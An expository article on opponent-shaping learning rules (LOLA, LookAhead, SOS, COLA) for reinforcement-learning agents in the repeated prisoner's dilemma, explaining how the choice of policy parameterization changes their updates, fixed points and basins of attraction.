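# Why cooperation-inducing learning rules for AI agents depend on how their policies are parameterized

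## Repeated games, policies and the numbers that encode them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error alongside other learning agents. When their goals partly conflict, the standard method, in which each agent adjusts itself to increase its own reward, often leaves all of them badly off. Learning-aware methods, also called opponent shaping, try to do better. Each agent still pursues its own reward, but it takes account of how its behaviour changes what the others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, LOLA, which brought pairs of self-interested agents to reciprocal cooperation. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) later found that this success depends on which numbers the programmer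 uses to represent an agent's behaviour.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It gives each player −2, while mutual cooperation would give each −1. Equivalently, each player starts every round at −2, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

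Repeating a game changes the problem because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. The usual model has no last round but applies a discount factor, here 0.96, so that a payoff *t* rounds ahead is multiplied by 0.96 to the power *t*. This is equivalent to a game that has a 4% chance of ending after each round. Rescaling the discounted total to an average per round makes permanent mutual cooperation worth −1 and permanent mutual defection worth −2.

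Always defecting is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, because cooperating against a player who always defects only loses points. There are infinitely many other equilibria, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns −1 per round, alternating between defection and cooperation earns about −1.47, and steady defection earns −1.92, because the defector gains in the first round and is punished in every later one. Two tit-for-tat players therefore have no reason to change.

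### Policies as five probabilities

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A memory-one policy depends only on the previous round, so five cooperation probabilities describe it completely, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD). The agent's own move comes first in these labels, so CD means that the agent cooperated and the other player defected. The same round is DC for the other player.

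| | start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| random play | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two such policies determine the probability of every future outcome, so the expected return has an exact formula. Let **p₀** be the probabilities of the four outcomes in round one, *P* the probabilities of moving from each outcome to each next one, and **r** the first player's payoffs (−1, −3, 0, −2). The first player's expected return is then *V* = **p₀**ᵀ(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹**r**, where γ is the discount factor. We can use this formula to calculate how a small change in one probability affects the return without simulating any games, which makes this a good setting for studying learning rules without sampling noise.

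### Why naive learners end in defection

A naive learner computes the slope of its own return with respect to its own parameters, treats the other agent as part of the scenery, and takes a small step uphill:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇<sub>θ¹</sub> *V*¹(θ¹, θ²)

Here θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' parameters and δ is the step size. The other agent does the same simultaneously.

The clearest account of what happens next comes from Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. They study policies that respond only to the other player's last move, which leaves two numbers: *p*, the chance of cooperating after the other cooperated, and *q*, the chance after the other defected. The difference *r* = *p* − *q* measures how strongly the policy reciprocates. Tit-for-tat has *r* = 1, while always-defect and random play both have *r* = 0. Suppose a player cooperates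 slightly more often. Each extra act costs 1, and it makes the other player cooperate *r* more often, which is worth 2*r*. The net gain is 2*r* − 1, so cooperating pays only against an opponent whose reciprocity exceeds one half. (With the discount of 0.96 the reward arrives a round late, and the threshold rises to about 0.52.)

Two learners near random play face opponents with a reciprocity of roughly zero. Each gets a higher payoff by cooperating less, so both cooperate less. Reciprocity does grow a little as this happens, because each learner more often faces an opponent who has just defected, and learning therefore cuts *q* faster than *p*. For two identical learners who adjust the probabilities themselves, Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas imply that the pair (*p*, *q*) moves along a circle centred on tit-for-tat. Starting from (½, ½), *q* reaches zero when *p* is still about 0.29. Reciprocity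 is then also about 0.29, short of one half, and nobody cooperates any more, so *p* no longer affects play.

Experiments support this argument. Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of naive learners with exact gradients, and the pairs ended with an average of −1.98 per round. In a rescaled version of the same game, Zhao and colleagues' naive learners ended with a cooperation probability of 0.00 after DD but 0.19 after CC, the kind of unused remnant the argument predicts. These learners could find tit-for-tat if they started close enough to it, but never did from near-random play. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) reports cooperative success in 8 of 100 runs with a different policy set-up, so it is probably safer to say that naive learners rarely find cooperation in general than that they never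 do.

In dynamical systems terms, a fixed point of a learning rule is a pair of policies that the rule leaves unchanged, and a basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at a given outcome. Shcherbinin and colleagues draw basins for the stag hunt, a simpler game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable even in a single round. Each agent has one cooperation probability, so all starting points fit in a square, where a curve separates those that lead to cooperation from those that lead to defection. With ordinary gradient learning, 27% of the starting points on their grid led to cooperation.

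In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the set of starting policies from which learning reaches cooperation is also small. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, suggest that constant defection often has the larger basin of attraction because it is the simpler equilibrium. Their learners, which remembered one round, failed to find cooperation even with very favourable payoffs. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, studied a game where cooperation gives the other player ten times what the cooperator gives up. They computed the direction of the payoff slope at 6,561 evenly spaced memory-one policies, each playing against a copy of itself. All four probabilities of cooperating fell at 3,269 of these points, and all four rose at only 1,424.

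The fixed points of a learning rule need not match the equilibria of the game. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, but *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows that it is not a fixed point of the equation behind Q-learning, a rule that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Naive gradient learning has fixed points that don't resemble any familiar strategy. For example, if both players' reciprocity *r* is exactly one half, the net gain 2*r* − 1 is zero and neither player has an incentive to change. The problem of which equilibrium a learning process reaches is called equilibrium selection. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes the cooperative equilibria of this game as notoriously hard for self-interested learners to reach.

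### Three ways to encode the same policy

A learning algorithm changes a policy by adjusting a list of numbers, called parameters. The parameterization is the map that turns these parameters into a policy. Two parameterizations are equivalent when they can express the same policies, and two policies are equal when they give the same action probabilities in every situation, including situations that never arise in play.

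The simplest choice is to use the five probabilities themselves as the parameters, which the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the direct parameterization. Its drawback is that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the algorithm has to bring them back into that range whenever an update takes them outside it.

Log-odds avoid this because any real number is a valid parameter. The parameter for a probability *p* is θ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the sigmoid function σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>) turns it back into a probability. A softened tit-for-tat with probabilities (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) becomes (2.2, 2.2, −2.2, 2.2, −2.2). However, policies without randomness would need infinite parameters, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes for the many-action version. An agent that learns in log-odds can therefore get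 as close as it likes to always-defect or tit-for-tat but cannot reach either, so the direct and log-odds encodings are equivalent only when every probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

The third encoding is a small neural network. Zhao and colleagues feed it six numbers that record whether each player last cooperated, last defected or has yet to move, and the network produces the probability of cooperating. The parameters are the network's weights, and many different lists of weights give the same policy. For example, a toy network with two adjustable weights, *a* and *w*, might cooperate with probability σ(*w* · max(0, *ax*) − 2), where *x* is 1 if the other player just cooperated and 0 otherwise. The lists (*a*, *w*) = (1, 4) and (2, 2) both cooperate with probability 0.88 after cooperation and 0.12 after defection, so no opponent could tell them apart. Larger networks have much more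 of this redundancy. Foerster and colleagues point out that an agent could permute the weights of a layer, which is one reason watching an opponent play can never reveal its exact parameters.

### What a change of encoding could alter

The mildest possible effect of an encoding is on the speed of learning. If learning reaches the same best policy under every encoding, a poor one mostly just slows it down. In the toy network, a gradient step changes the strength of the response to cooperation in proportion to *a*² + *w*², which is 17 for the list (1, 4) and 8 for the list (2, 2), so the same policy under the same incentive changes about twice as fast in the first form as in the second. Such effects are familiar with a single learner. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) reports that convergence rates under softmax, which extends log-odds to many actions, can worsen exponentially with the parameters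 of the problem, and proposes a different map with a polynomial guarantee.

An encoding can also alter the fixed points. With weights of either (0, 0) or (1, 0), the toy network cooperates with probability 0.12 whatever the other player does. From (1, 0), a gradient step can raise *w*, and the agent starts to reciprocate. From (0, 0), a small change in either weight alone has no effect, so both slopes are zero and the weights do not change, however much reciprocity would increase the agent's payoff. Switching between probabilities and log-odds does not alter fixed points away from 0 and 1, because a slope that is zero in one is also zero in the other.

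Parameterization affects cooperation most by changing the basins of attraction, which can happen even when the fixed points stay where they are. For example, two identical naive learners that start at *p* = 0.98 and *q* = 0.55 are very forgiving and cooperate in about 96% of rounds. To keep the algebra short, we assume that they maximize their long-run average payoff and take very small steps. Their reciprocity is 0.43, below the threshold, so both *p* and *q* fall. If the parameters are the probabilities, *p* at first falls about 27 times as fast as *q*, and the pair ends at *q* = 0 with no cooperation. Log-odds parameters multiply the step in *p* by [*p*(1 − *p*)]² and the step in *q* by [*q*(1 − *q*)]², a factor that is tiny when the probability is near 1. Now *q* at first falls about six times as fast as *p*. Reciprocity climbs to one half, and learning stops near *p* = 0.96 and *q* =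 0.46, where the two still cooperate in about 92% of rounds.

The game, the starting behaviour and the motives were the same in both cases. Naive learning still leads to defection from random play under both encodings, but the comparison shows how a difference in relative speeds can change the outcome when learning has more than one possible endpoint.

The choice between two encodings of the same behaviour can affect whether agents cooperate, as can other arbitrary choices in a learning rule, such as the learning rate. Wolfe and Plotkin found that a population of 2,500 naive learners with one shared learning rate ended in defection, while a population with widely varying rates settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat. But a learning rate is an explicit part of the rule, and the agent's owner can set it. The choice of encoding is harder to justify for a learning-aware agent, which must predict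 how the other agent will learn and therefore needs an encoding for an opponent whose parameters it may never see. Zhao and colleagues conclude that LOLA is ill-specified in that situation, because two encodings of the same opponent can call for different updates and the opponent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

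## How a learning-aware update works and why it can reach tit-for-tat

When two agents learn together, how one behaves affects the direction in which the other learns. A naive learner ignores this effect and treats the other agent as fixed, whereas LOLA includes the effect when calculating its update.

### The update, step by step

Take agent 1's side (agent 2 does the same with the labels swapped), and write ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the slopes with respect to θ¹ and θ². Agent 1 first predicts agent 2's next learning step, assuming that agent 2 is a naive learner:

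Δθ² = η ∇₂*V*²(θ¹, θ²)

The number η is the lookahead rate, the step size that agent 1 assumes for agent 2. Agent 1 then evaluates its own return as if agent 2 had already taken the step:

*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + η ∇₂*V*²(θ¹, θ²))

Finally, agent 1 moves its parameters in the direction that increases this quantity fastest. These parameters affect agent 1's return directly, and they also appear inside ∇₂*V*², because what agent 2 gains by changing depends on what agent 1 does. Agent 1 accounts for both effects by differentiating through agent 2's step.

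Foerster and colleagues did not work with this direct form. They assumed that agent 2's step is small and used a first-order expansion:

*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ *V*¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂*V*¹(θ¹, θ²)

The added part predicts how much agent 2's step will help or hurt agent 1. The slope of the whole expression with respect to θ¹ is the sum of three terms:

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
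| ∇₁*V*¹ | own gradient | how agent 1's return changes if agent 2 stays put |
| η (∇₁∇₂*V*¹) ∇₂*V*² | anticipation term | how agent 1's own gradient shifts once agent 2 has moved |
| η (∇₁∇₂*V*²) ∇₂*V*¹ | shaping term | how agent 1 can turn agent 2's step to its own advantage |

The shaping term is the product of a vector and a matrix. The vector ∇₂*V*¹ measures how each of agent 2's parameters affects agent 1's return, and so identifies which changes in agent 2 would benefit agent 1. The matrix ∇₁∇₂*V*² is a mixed second derivative. Each entry measures how much a small change in one of agent 1's parameters alters agent 2's incentive to change one of its own. The product is the direction in which agent 1 should change its parameters to give agent 2 more incentive to learn changes that benefit agent 1.

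Foerster and colleagues wanted to isolate this effect, so they dropped the anticipation term. The original LOLA rule is therefore

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁*V*¹ + δη (∇₁∇₂*V*²) ∇₂*V*¹

where δ is agent 1's own step size. Later versions keep all three terms. *DiCE* (2018) introduced a way to estimate derivatives of any order from sampled games, which lets agents optimize the direct form without the expansion. The choice between the two forms seems to matter little. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, found only one game in which they led to different behaviour. This was Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and a crash is disastrous for both. At high lookahead rates, agents using the expansion crashed and agents using the direct form swerved.

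In all of these versions, agent 1 needs agent 2's parameters and payoffs, and it has to assume a learning rule for agent 2. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this assumption among LOLA's main limitations. It also lists the high variance of second derivatives estimated from samples and the neglect of anything beyond the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

### Anticipation without shaping

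The idea of predicting the other agent's step predates LOLA. In *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, Zhang and Lesser (2010) proposed that each player forecast the other's next strategy and follow the slope of its own payoff against that forecast. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) named this rule LookAhead in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. To first order, it consists of the agent's own gradient plus the anticipation term. A LookAhead agent computes the same Δθ² as a LOLA agent but treats it as a constant, so it adapts to the other agent's predicted step without being rewarded for influencing that step.

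LookAhead arguably describes simultaneous learning more accurately than LOLA does. Letcher and colleagues point out that agent 2 computes its next step from agent 1's current parameters and cannot see the new ones until the step after that. Agent 1's update therefore cannot change the step that a LOLA agent tries to influence. Shaping can still benefit agent 1, because agent 2 will respond to agent 1's new behaviour in later steps.

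Zhang and Lesser wanted to make learning more stable. In some games naive learners circle an equilibrium without ever reaching it, and the forecast damps this motion. They proved that in any two-player, two-action game, very small steps and a short enough forecast bring the players' strategies to a Nash equilibrium, even if only one player uses the rule. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, however, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Letcher and colleagues found that LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated game too. Competitive gradient descent is a related method that builds on LookAhead's terms and has no shaping term. Willi and colleagues report that its agents ended in mutual defection even at a high lookahead rate.

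### Why the shaping term favours reciprocity

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to work out the terms by hand. Suppose that both agents start from random play, use the five cooperation probabilities as their parameters, and discount by 0.96 per round. The formulas then give these slopes for agent 1:

| | start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| own gradient | −1 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
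| shaping term | 0 | +278η | −278η | +278η | −278η |

The own gradient is negative everywhere because agent 2 does not reciprocate. The shaping term, however, is positive after agent 2 has cooperated (CC and DC) and negative after it has defected (CD and DD), whatever agent 1's own previous move was. Agent 1 would benefit in any situation if agent 2 cooperated more, but agent 2 will learn to do so only to the extent that cooperating benefits it, which requires agent 1 to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection. These signs match tit-for-tat, although the rule does not explicitly include reciprocity.

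Shaping outweighs the agent's own gradient after CC and DC once the lookahead rate exceeds about 0.022. Below that rate, the agents reciprocate slightly more than naive learners would, but all five cooperation probabilities still fall. For agents that learn in log-odds, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.35.

The same example shows why anticipating agent 2's next step does not by itself lead to cooperation. The predicted step lowers agent 2's probability of cooperating by the same amount after every outcome. Agent 2 therefore remains just as unresponsive to what agent 1 does, and agent 1 still only loses by cooperating. All five of LookAhead's slopes stay negative for any size of predicted step that keeps the probabilities valid.

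The zero in the first column means that shaping does not push agent 1 to cooperate in the opening round. That push has to come from agent 1's own gradient, which turns positive once the other agent's reciprocity passes the threshold of about one half. So shaping first makes both agents responsive, and each then learns to cooperate because cooperating with a responsive partner increases its own return.

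Meulemans and colleagues reached a similar explanation through experiments that separated the two stages. They first trained a learning-aware agent against naive learners only, and it learned to extort them using policies close to a family that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. One policy in this family cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. A player who always cooperates against it averages about −1.57 per round, which is better than the −2 from mutual defection, while the extortioner averages −0.71. A naive learner learns to cooperate with the extortioner because its reciprocity, 5/7, is above the threshold.

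Learning-aware agents found such policies even when they began by always defecting. At that point, the only non-zero slope was for the probability of cooperating after DC, that is, of rewarding a partner who had just cooperated.

Meulemans and colleagues then paired two trained extortioners. Neither could shape the other quickly, so each faced a highly responsive partner. Each could increase its own reward by cooperating more, and the pair moved from extortion to mutual cooperation.

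LOLA has both ingredients. A LOLA agent models the other agent as a naive learner, which gives it an incentive to become responsive. But this modeled learner starts from the other agent's actual parameters and is still close to them after one small step, so each agent's return also reflects play against its real, increasingly responsive partner.

If this explanation is right, agents that look further ahead should do worse. When an agent imagines its opponent taking many naive learning steps, the imagined opponent becomes less like the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues tested this with exact gradients and 64 random seeds. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while pairs that looked 20 steps ahead earned little. One of the final policies from the 20-step pairs, held fixed, extorted a new naive learner, so these agents had not become unconditional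 defectors. Mixing in the plain gradient against the other agent's current policy improved the returns of pairs with long lookahead.

On this account, LOLA benefits from a false assumption. When two LOLA agents play each other, each one's update treats the other as a naive learner, which makes responsiveness look worthwhile. Meulemans and colleagues trained groups of only learning-aware agents using their own method, in which agents shape only the naive learners they actually meet. These groups could not escape mutual defection, but adding naive learners fixed this.

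### The original results

Foerster and colleagues ran LOLA pairs alongside their naive ones, 50 of each, first with exact gradients and then with gradients that the agents estimated from sampled games:

| | match with tit-for-tat | average return per round |
|---|---|---|
| naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 |

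Naive learners scored about 20% even though their returns almost exactly matched those of constant defection, so the measure probably gives credit for partial agreement, and 81.0% should not be read as the share of runs that ended in tit-for-tat. LOLA pairs' returns came close to the −1 of full cooperation, and sampling noise lowered them by about a tenth of a point. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reran the exact version and obtained similar returns, −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

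Foerster and colleagues also paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner. The LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would, but the LOLA agent gained more, as the extortion account would predict. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each, so in this game an agent does better by using LOLA whichever of the two rules its partner uses.

Agents might try to exploit LOLA by modelling it, which could start an arms race. A second-order agent, which assumes that its opponent is a LOLA learner, scored only −1.17 against one, less than it would have scored by using LOLA itself. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since it covers one game and one more sophisticated opponent. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

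The original LOLA experiments also included a harder environment, the Coin Game, with recurrent neural networks as policies. Two agents, one red and one blue, move around a grid collecting red and blue coins, and each loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of that agent's colour. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. When LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its play. So LOLA produced some cooperation between neural networks from the start.

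### SOS: keeping the fixed points

As an awkward side effect, the shaping term can move a pair of LOLA agents away from an equilibrium at which neither could gain by changing alone. At a fixed point of naive learning, the gradient of each agent's value with respect to its own parameters is zero. The anticipation term is then also zero because it contains ∇₂*V*², agent 2's own gradient. The shaping term instead contains ∇₂*V*¹, which is usually not zero because agent 1 would nearly always benefit if agent 2 behaved differently.

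Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant because each agent acts as if the other will give way. They constructed a small game in which this leaves both agents worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the same behaviour allows shaping agents to leave mutual defection, so a good fix would have to prevent the harm while preserving the shaping.

Their method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number *p* between 0 and 1 and leaves the own gradient and the anticipation term alone. With *p* = 0 the rule is LookAhead, and with *p* = 1 it is LOLA with all three terms. SOS recalculates *p* at every step, subject to two limits:

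- If the shaping term points against LookAhead's update, *p* shrinks until shaping can cancel no more than a set fraction of that update. Letcher and colleagues used one half.
- If the agents' combined own gradient is shorter than a set length (0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma), *p* can be no larger than the square of that gradient's length. Shaping therefore fades out near a fixed point.

Letcher and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, SOS can converge only to fixed points of naive learning. It also converges to stable fixed points from nearby starting points, and it almost surely avoids the unstable ones known as strict saddles. In 300 runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, with final policies and losses almost identical to LOLA's.

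The proofs do not explain that success, because the equilibria that SOS is guaranteed to respect include always defecting. They also have little bearing on reaching tit-for-tat in log-odds, where no finite parameters encode it. Cooperation under SOS still depends on the shaping term's effect early in training, before *p* shrinks.

### COLA: making the assumptions agree

The other repair aims to correct LOLA's false assumption that its opponent is a naive learner. One could instead assume a LOLA opponent, then an opponent that assumes a LOLA opponent, and so on. If the resulting updates converge, their limit is a pair of rules that predict each other correctly. But each level requires higher-order derivatives than the last, and Willi and colleagues showed that the sequence can diverge at high lookahead rates.

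Consistent LOLA, or COLA, looks for the end of this chain directly. Let *f*¹ and *f*² be the two agents' updates, each a function of both agents' parameters. They are consistent if

*f*¹ = α ∇₁[*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + *f*²)] and *f*² = α ∇₂[*V*²(θ¹ + *f*¹, θ²)]

where α is both the learning rate and the lookahead rate. Each agent then responds to the step that the other really takes, including the way that step depends on its own parameters. Willi and colleagues trained two neural networks to output *f*¹ and *f*², adjusting them until the equations held as nearly as possible over many randomly chosen pairs of policies. This needs only second derivatives.

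Willi and colleagues proved that agents with consistent assumptions can also leave fixed points, so inconsistency is not why LOLA leaves them, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. They also proved that the consistency equations can have more than one solution, so consistency alone does not determine how an agent should learn. In practice, though, separate training runs found similar solutions.

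In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every algorithm Willi and colleagues tried ended in mutual defection at a lookahead rate of 0.03. Their agents learned in log-odds, so this fits the estimate above that shaping needs a rate of roughly 0.35 to win out when play starts out random. At a rate of 1.0, COLA agents earned close to the best possible total payoff. Willi and colleagues describe the resulting policies in one place as a noisier relative of tit-for-tat and in another as not tit-for-tat, so it is safer to say only that COLA reached cooperation. The networks also satisfied the equations less well here than in the other games. Still, the result suggests that shaping can produce cooperation without imagining a naive opponent.

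According to Zhao and colleagues, LOLA is sensitive to how a policy is encoded because it uses ordinary gradients, which are slopes with respect to an agent's parameters rather than its behaviour. SOS and COLA, which repair other problems in LOLA, still use these gradients. COLA makes the two agents agree about each other's next step, but that step is still a change in parameters. SOS may even increase the dependence on the encoding, because its two limits use the angles and lengths of parameter updates.

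## Where the choice of parameters enters the update

In a LOLA update, agent 1 predicts agent 2's learning step and then takes its own. Both steps are changes in parameters. The agents' returns depend only on their policies, so when a programmer encodes the same policy with different parameters, any difference in the update comes from converting one set of parameters into the other.

### The transformation rule

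Suppose that agent 2's parameters θ² are a smooth function of some new parameters φ². The Jacobian *J*₂ is the matrix of slopes ∂θ²/∂φ², which record how fast each old parameter changes with each new one. By the chain rule, the slope of agent 2's return with respect to the new parameters is *J*₂ᵀ∇₂*V*², so a naive step at rate η is

Δφ² = η *J*₂ᵀ ∇₂*V*²

Multiplying by the Jacobian again converts this step back into the old parameters:

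Δθ² ≈ *J*₂ Δφ² = η *J*₂*J*₂ᵀ ∇₂*V*²

Under the old encoding, the step would have been η∇₂*V*². Re-encoding agent 2 therefore multiplies its anticipated step by the matrix *G*₂ = *J*₂*J*₂ᵀ, which can change the step's length and direction. This formula is exact when the re-encoding is linear, and otherwise it is a good approximation for small steps.

The simplest case is a change of units. Song, Song and Ermon (2018) point out in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* that rescaling a parameter so that its value doubles halves the gradient. The learner then adds half as much to a number twice as large, so it moves a quarter as far in the original units. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) derives the corresponding factor for general re-encodings, a transposed Jacobian, and concludes that the ordinary gradient depends on the parameterization.

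*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) traces the problem to gradient descent's unstated assumption that the distance between two lists of parameters is Euclidean. A programmer who re-encodes the model and applies only the chain rule changes this measure of distance without noticing. Writing the measure down and converting it along with the parameters would remove the discrepancy, but someone would still have to choose which encoding's Euclidean distance to start from.

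The choice of parameters can also change an update's direction, which is less obvious than a change in its length. Suppose an opponent responds only to the other player's last move, cooperating with probability *p* after cooperation and *q* after defection. Its policy can be stored as *p* and *q*, or as *q* and the reciprocity *r* = *p* − *q*. If the slopes of the opponent's return are 2 for *p* and −1 for *q*, the update in the first encoding raises *p* by 2η and lowers *q* by η. In the second, raising *q* with *r* held fixed also raises *p*, so the slope for *q* becomes 2 − 1 = 1, while the slope for *r* is 2. The update therefore raises *q* by η and *r* by 2η, and since *p* = *q* + *r*, *p* rises by 3η. With the same initial policy and incentives, the opponent becomes stricter after defection in the first encoding and more forgiving in the second.

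Both steps increase the opponent's own return, and no encoding can make the step decrease it, because multiplying a gradient by *JJ*ᵀ never makes it point downhill. But the encoding can determine whether the step helps or harms agent 1. If agent 1 gains 1 for each unit increase in *p* and 3 for each unit increase in *q*, the first predicted step lowers its return by η and the second raises it by 6η. A LOLA agent would therefore try to discourage the opponent's learning under the first encoding and encourage it under the second.

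Agent 1's own encoding has a Jacobian *J*₁, and *G*₁ = *J*₁*J*₁ᵀ multiplies agent 1's own step in the same way. To first order in the lookahead rate, the complete update is

Δθ¹ ≈ δ *G*₁ [ ∇₁*V*¹ + η (∇₁∇₂*V*¹) *G*₂ ∇₂*V*² + η (∇₁∇₂*V*²) *G*₂ ∇₂*V*¹ ]

The original LOLA rule leaves out the middle term. The matrix *G*₁ is outside the brackets, so it multiplies every term in agent 1's update. The matrix *G*₂ appears in the anticipation and shaping terms but not in agent 1's own gradient, so it changes the relative weights of the terms.

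### Naive learning: the same fixed points with different basins

A naive learner's update is just δ*G*₁∇₁*V*¹. If the Jacobian is invertible, the update is zero only where ∇₁*V*¹ is zero. Re-encoding therefore does not move any interior fixed point (one where no probability is 0 or 1). It can still change the paths learning takes, the basins of attraction, and whether a fixed point is stable.

The last of these may be surprising, because it cannot happen to a single learner. A single learner has one return to maximize, whose peaks remain peaks in any smooth coordinates, and small enough gradient steps climb them. Two learners maximize different returns, and whether they converge can depend on how fast each reacts to the other.

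Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, analyzed how learning rates affect stability for two players with one parameter each. Changing a parameter's units has the same effect as changing its learning rate. If player 2's parameter *y* is written as *cv* and player 2 updates *v* instead, *y* moves *c*² times as fast. A Nash equilibrium that is stable at one ratio of learning rates is stable at every ratio, but a stable fixed point that is not a Nash equilibrium becomes unstable at some ratio. Near the fixed point in one of their examples, player 1's parameter *x* changes at the rate 0.4*x* − *y*, and *y* changes at the rate *x* − *y*. Player 1 is at a local maximum of its own cost and would drift away, but player 2's reaction pulls it back. The fixed point is stable only if player 2 learns more than 0.4 times as fast as player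 1. Writing *y* = *v*/2 slows player 2 to a quarter of its original speed, which makes the fixed point unstable.

The result for Nash equilibria does not extend to players with several parameters each. A memory-one policy has five parameters, so an equilibrium that is stable under naive learning in one parameterization could be unstable in another.

Changes in the basins are easier to see in an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019). They studied a game in which two players choose positions on a circle, each wanting to be near a favourite spot but far from the other player. The game has two stable equilibria. When both players learned at the same rate, two marked starting points led to the same equilibrium. When one player learned ten times as fast as the other,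 the outcomes from those starting points changed, although the equilibria had not moved. The slower player tended to end up better off, because the faster one settled at its best position given the slower one's, then adjusted as the slower one moved. Writing one player's position as about 3.2 times a new parameter would produce the same tenfold difference in learning speed.

None of this gives a general reason to expect one encoding to favour cooperation. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, found a similar ambiguity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their agents estimate the value of each action and, at each update, move their working estimates only a fraction of the way towards the newly learned ones. The fraction does not change which pairs of strategies are equilibria, but it affects how often the agents learn to always defect and how often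 they learn Grim Trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects. Smaller fractions made cooperation more likely in some cases and defection more likely in others, depending on the payoffs, the discount factor and the amount of random exploration.

### LOLA: the fixed points move as well

At an interior equilibrium of naive learning, only the shaping term of the LOLA update survives. With both encodings included, agent 1's step is

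δη *G*₁ (∇₁∇₂*V*²) *G*₂ ∇₂*V*¹

If this is not zero, agent 1 leaves the equilibrium. Agent 1's own encoding cannot change whether that happens, because an invertible *G*₁ maps only the zero vector to zero. The same argument holds away from equilibrium, so agent 1's encoding has no effect on where its LOLA update stops, just as in naive learning. Agent 2's encoding does have an effect, because *G*₂ multiplies ∇₂*V*¹ before the mixed derivative acts on it. A different *G*₂ can therefore change the size and direction of the push, and so change where agent 1 stops.

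When two LOLA agents can read each other's parameters, agent 2's encoding affects both how agent 2 learns and what agent 1 predicts. Only the effect on agent 1's prediction changes the fixed points. If agent 1 has to build a model of agent 2 from observed play, *G*₂ comes instead from the model's encoding, which agent 1's programmer chose and which may be completely different from the one agent 2 learns in.

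Fixed points at the edge of the policy space are somewhat harder to move. If an agent learns probabilities directly and its own gradient pushes one firmly against 0 or 1, a small shaping term will not pull it away. But the agent's own gradient is zero for situations that never arise in play, so it does not oppose the shaping term there. This is how learning-aware agents begin to leave mutual defection.

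### A worked example: the tandem game

Letcher and colleagues named their example of arrogant shaping the tandem game. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. They move smoothly only if the forces roughly cancel, but each would rather pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to minimize, are

*L*¹ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and *L*² = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*

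With *s* = *x* + *y*, the total loss is 2*s*² − 2*s*. Each naive learner's loss has slope 2*s* − 2 in its own parameter, so both learners stop changing at *s* = 1, where the total loss is 0.

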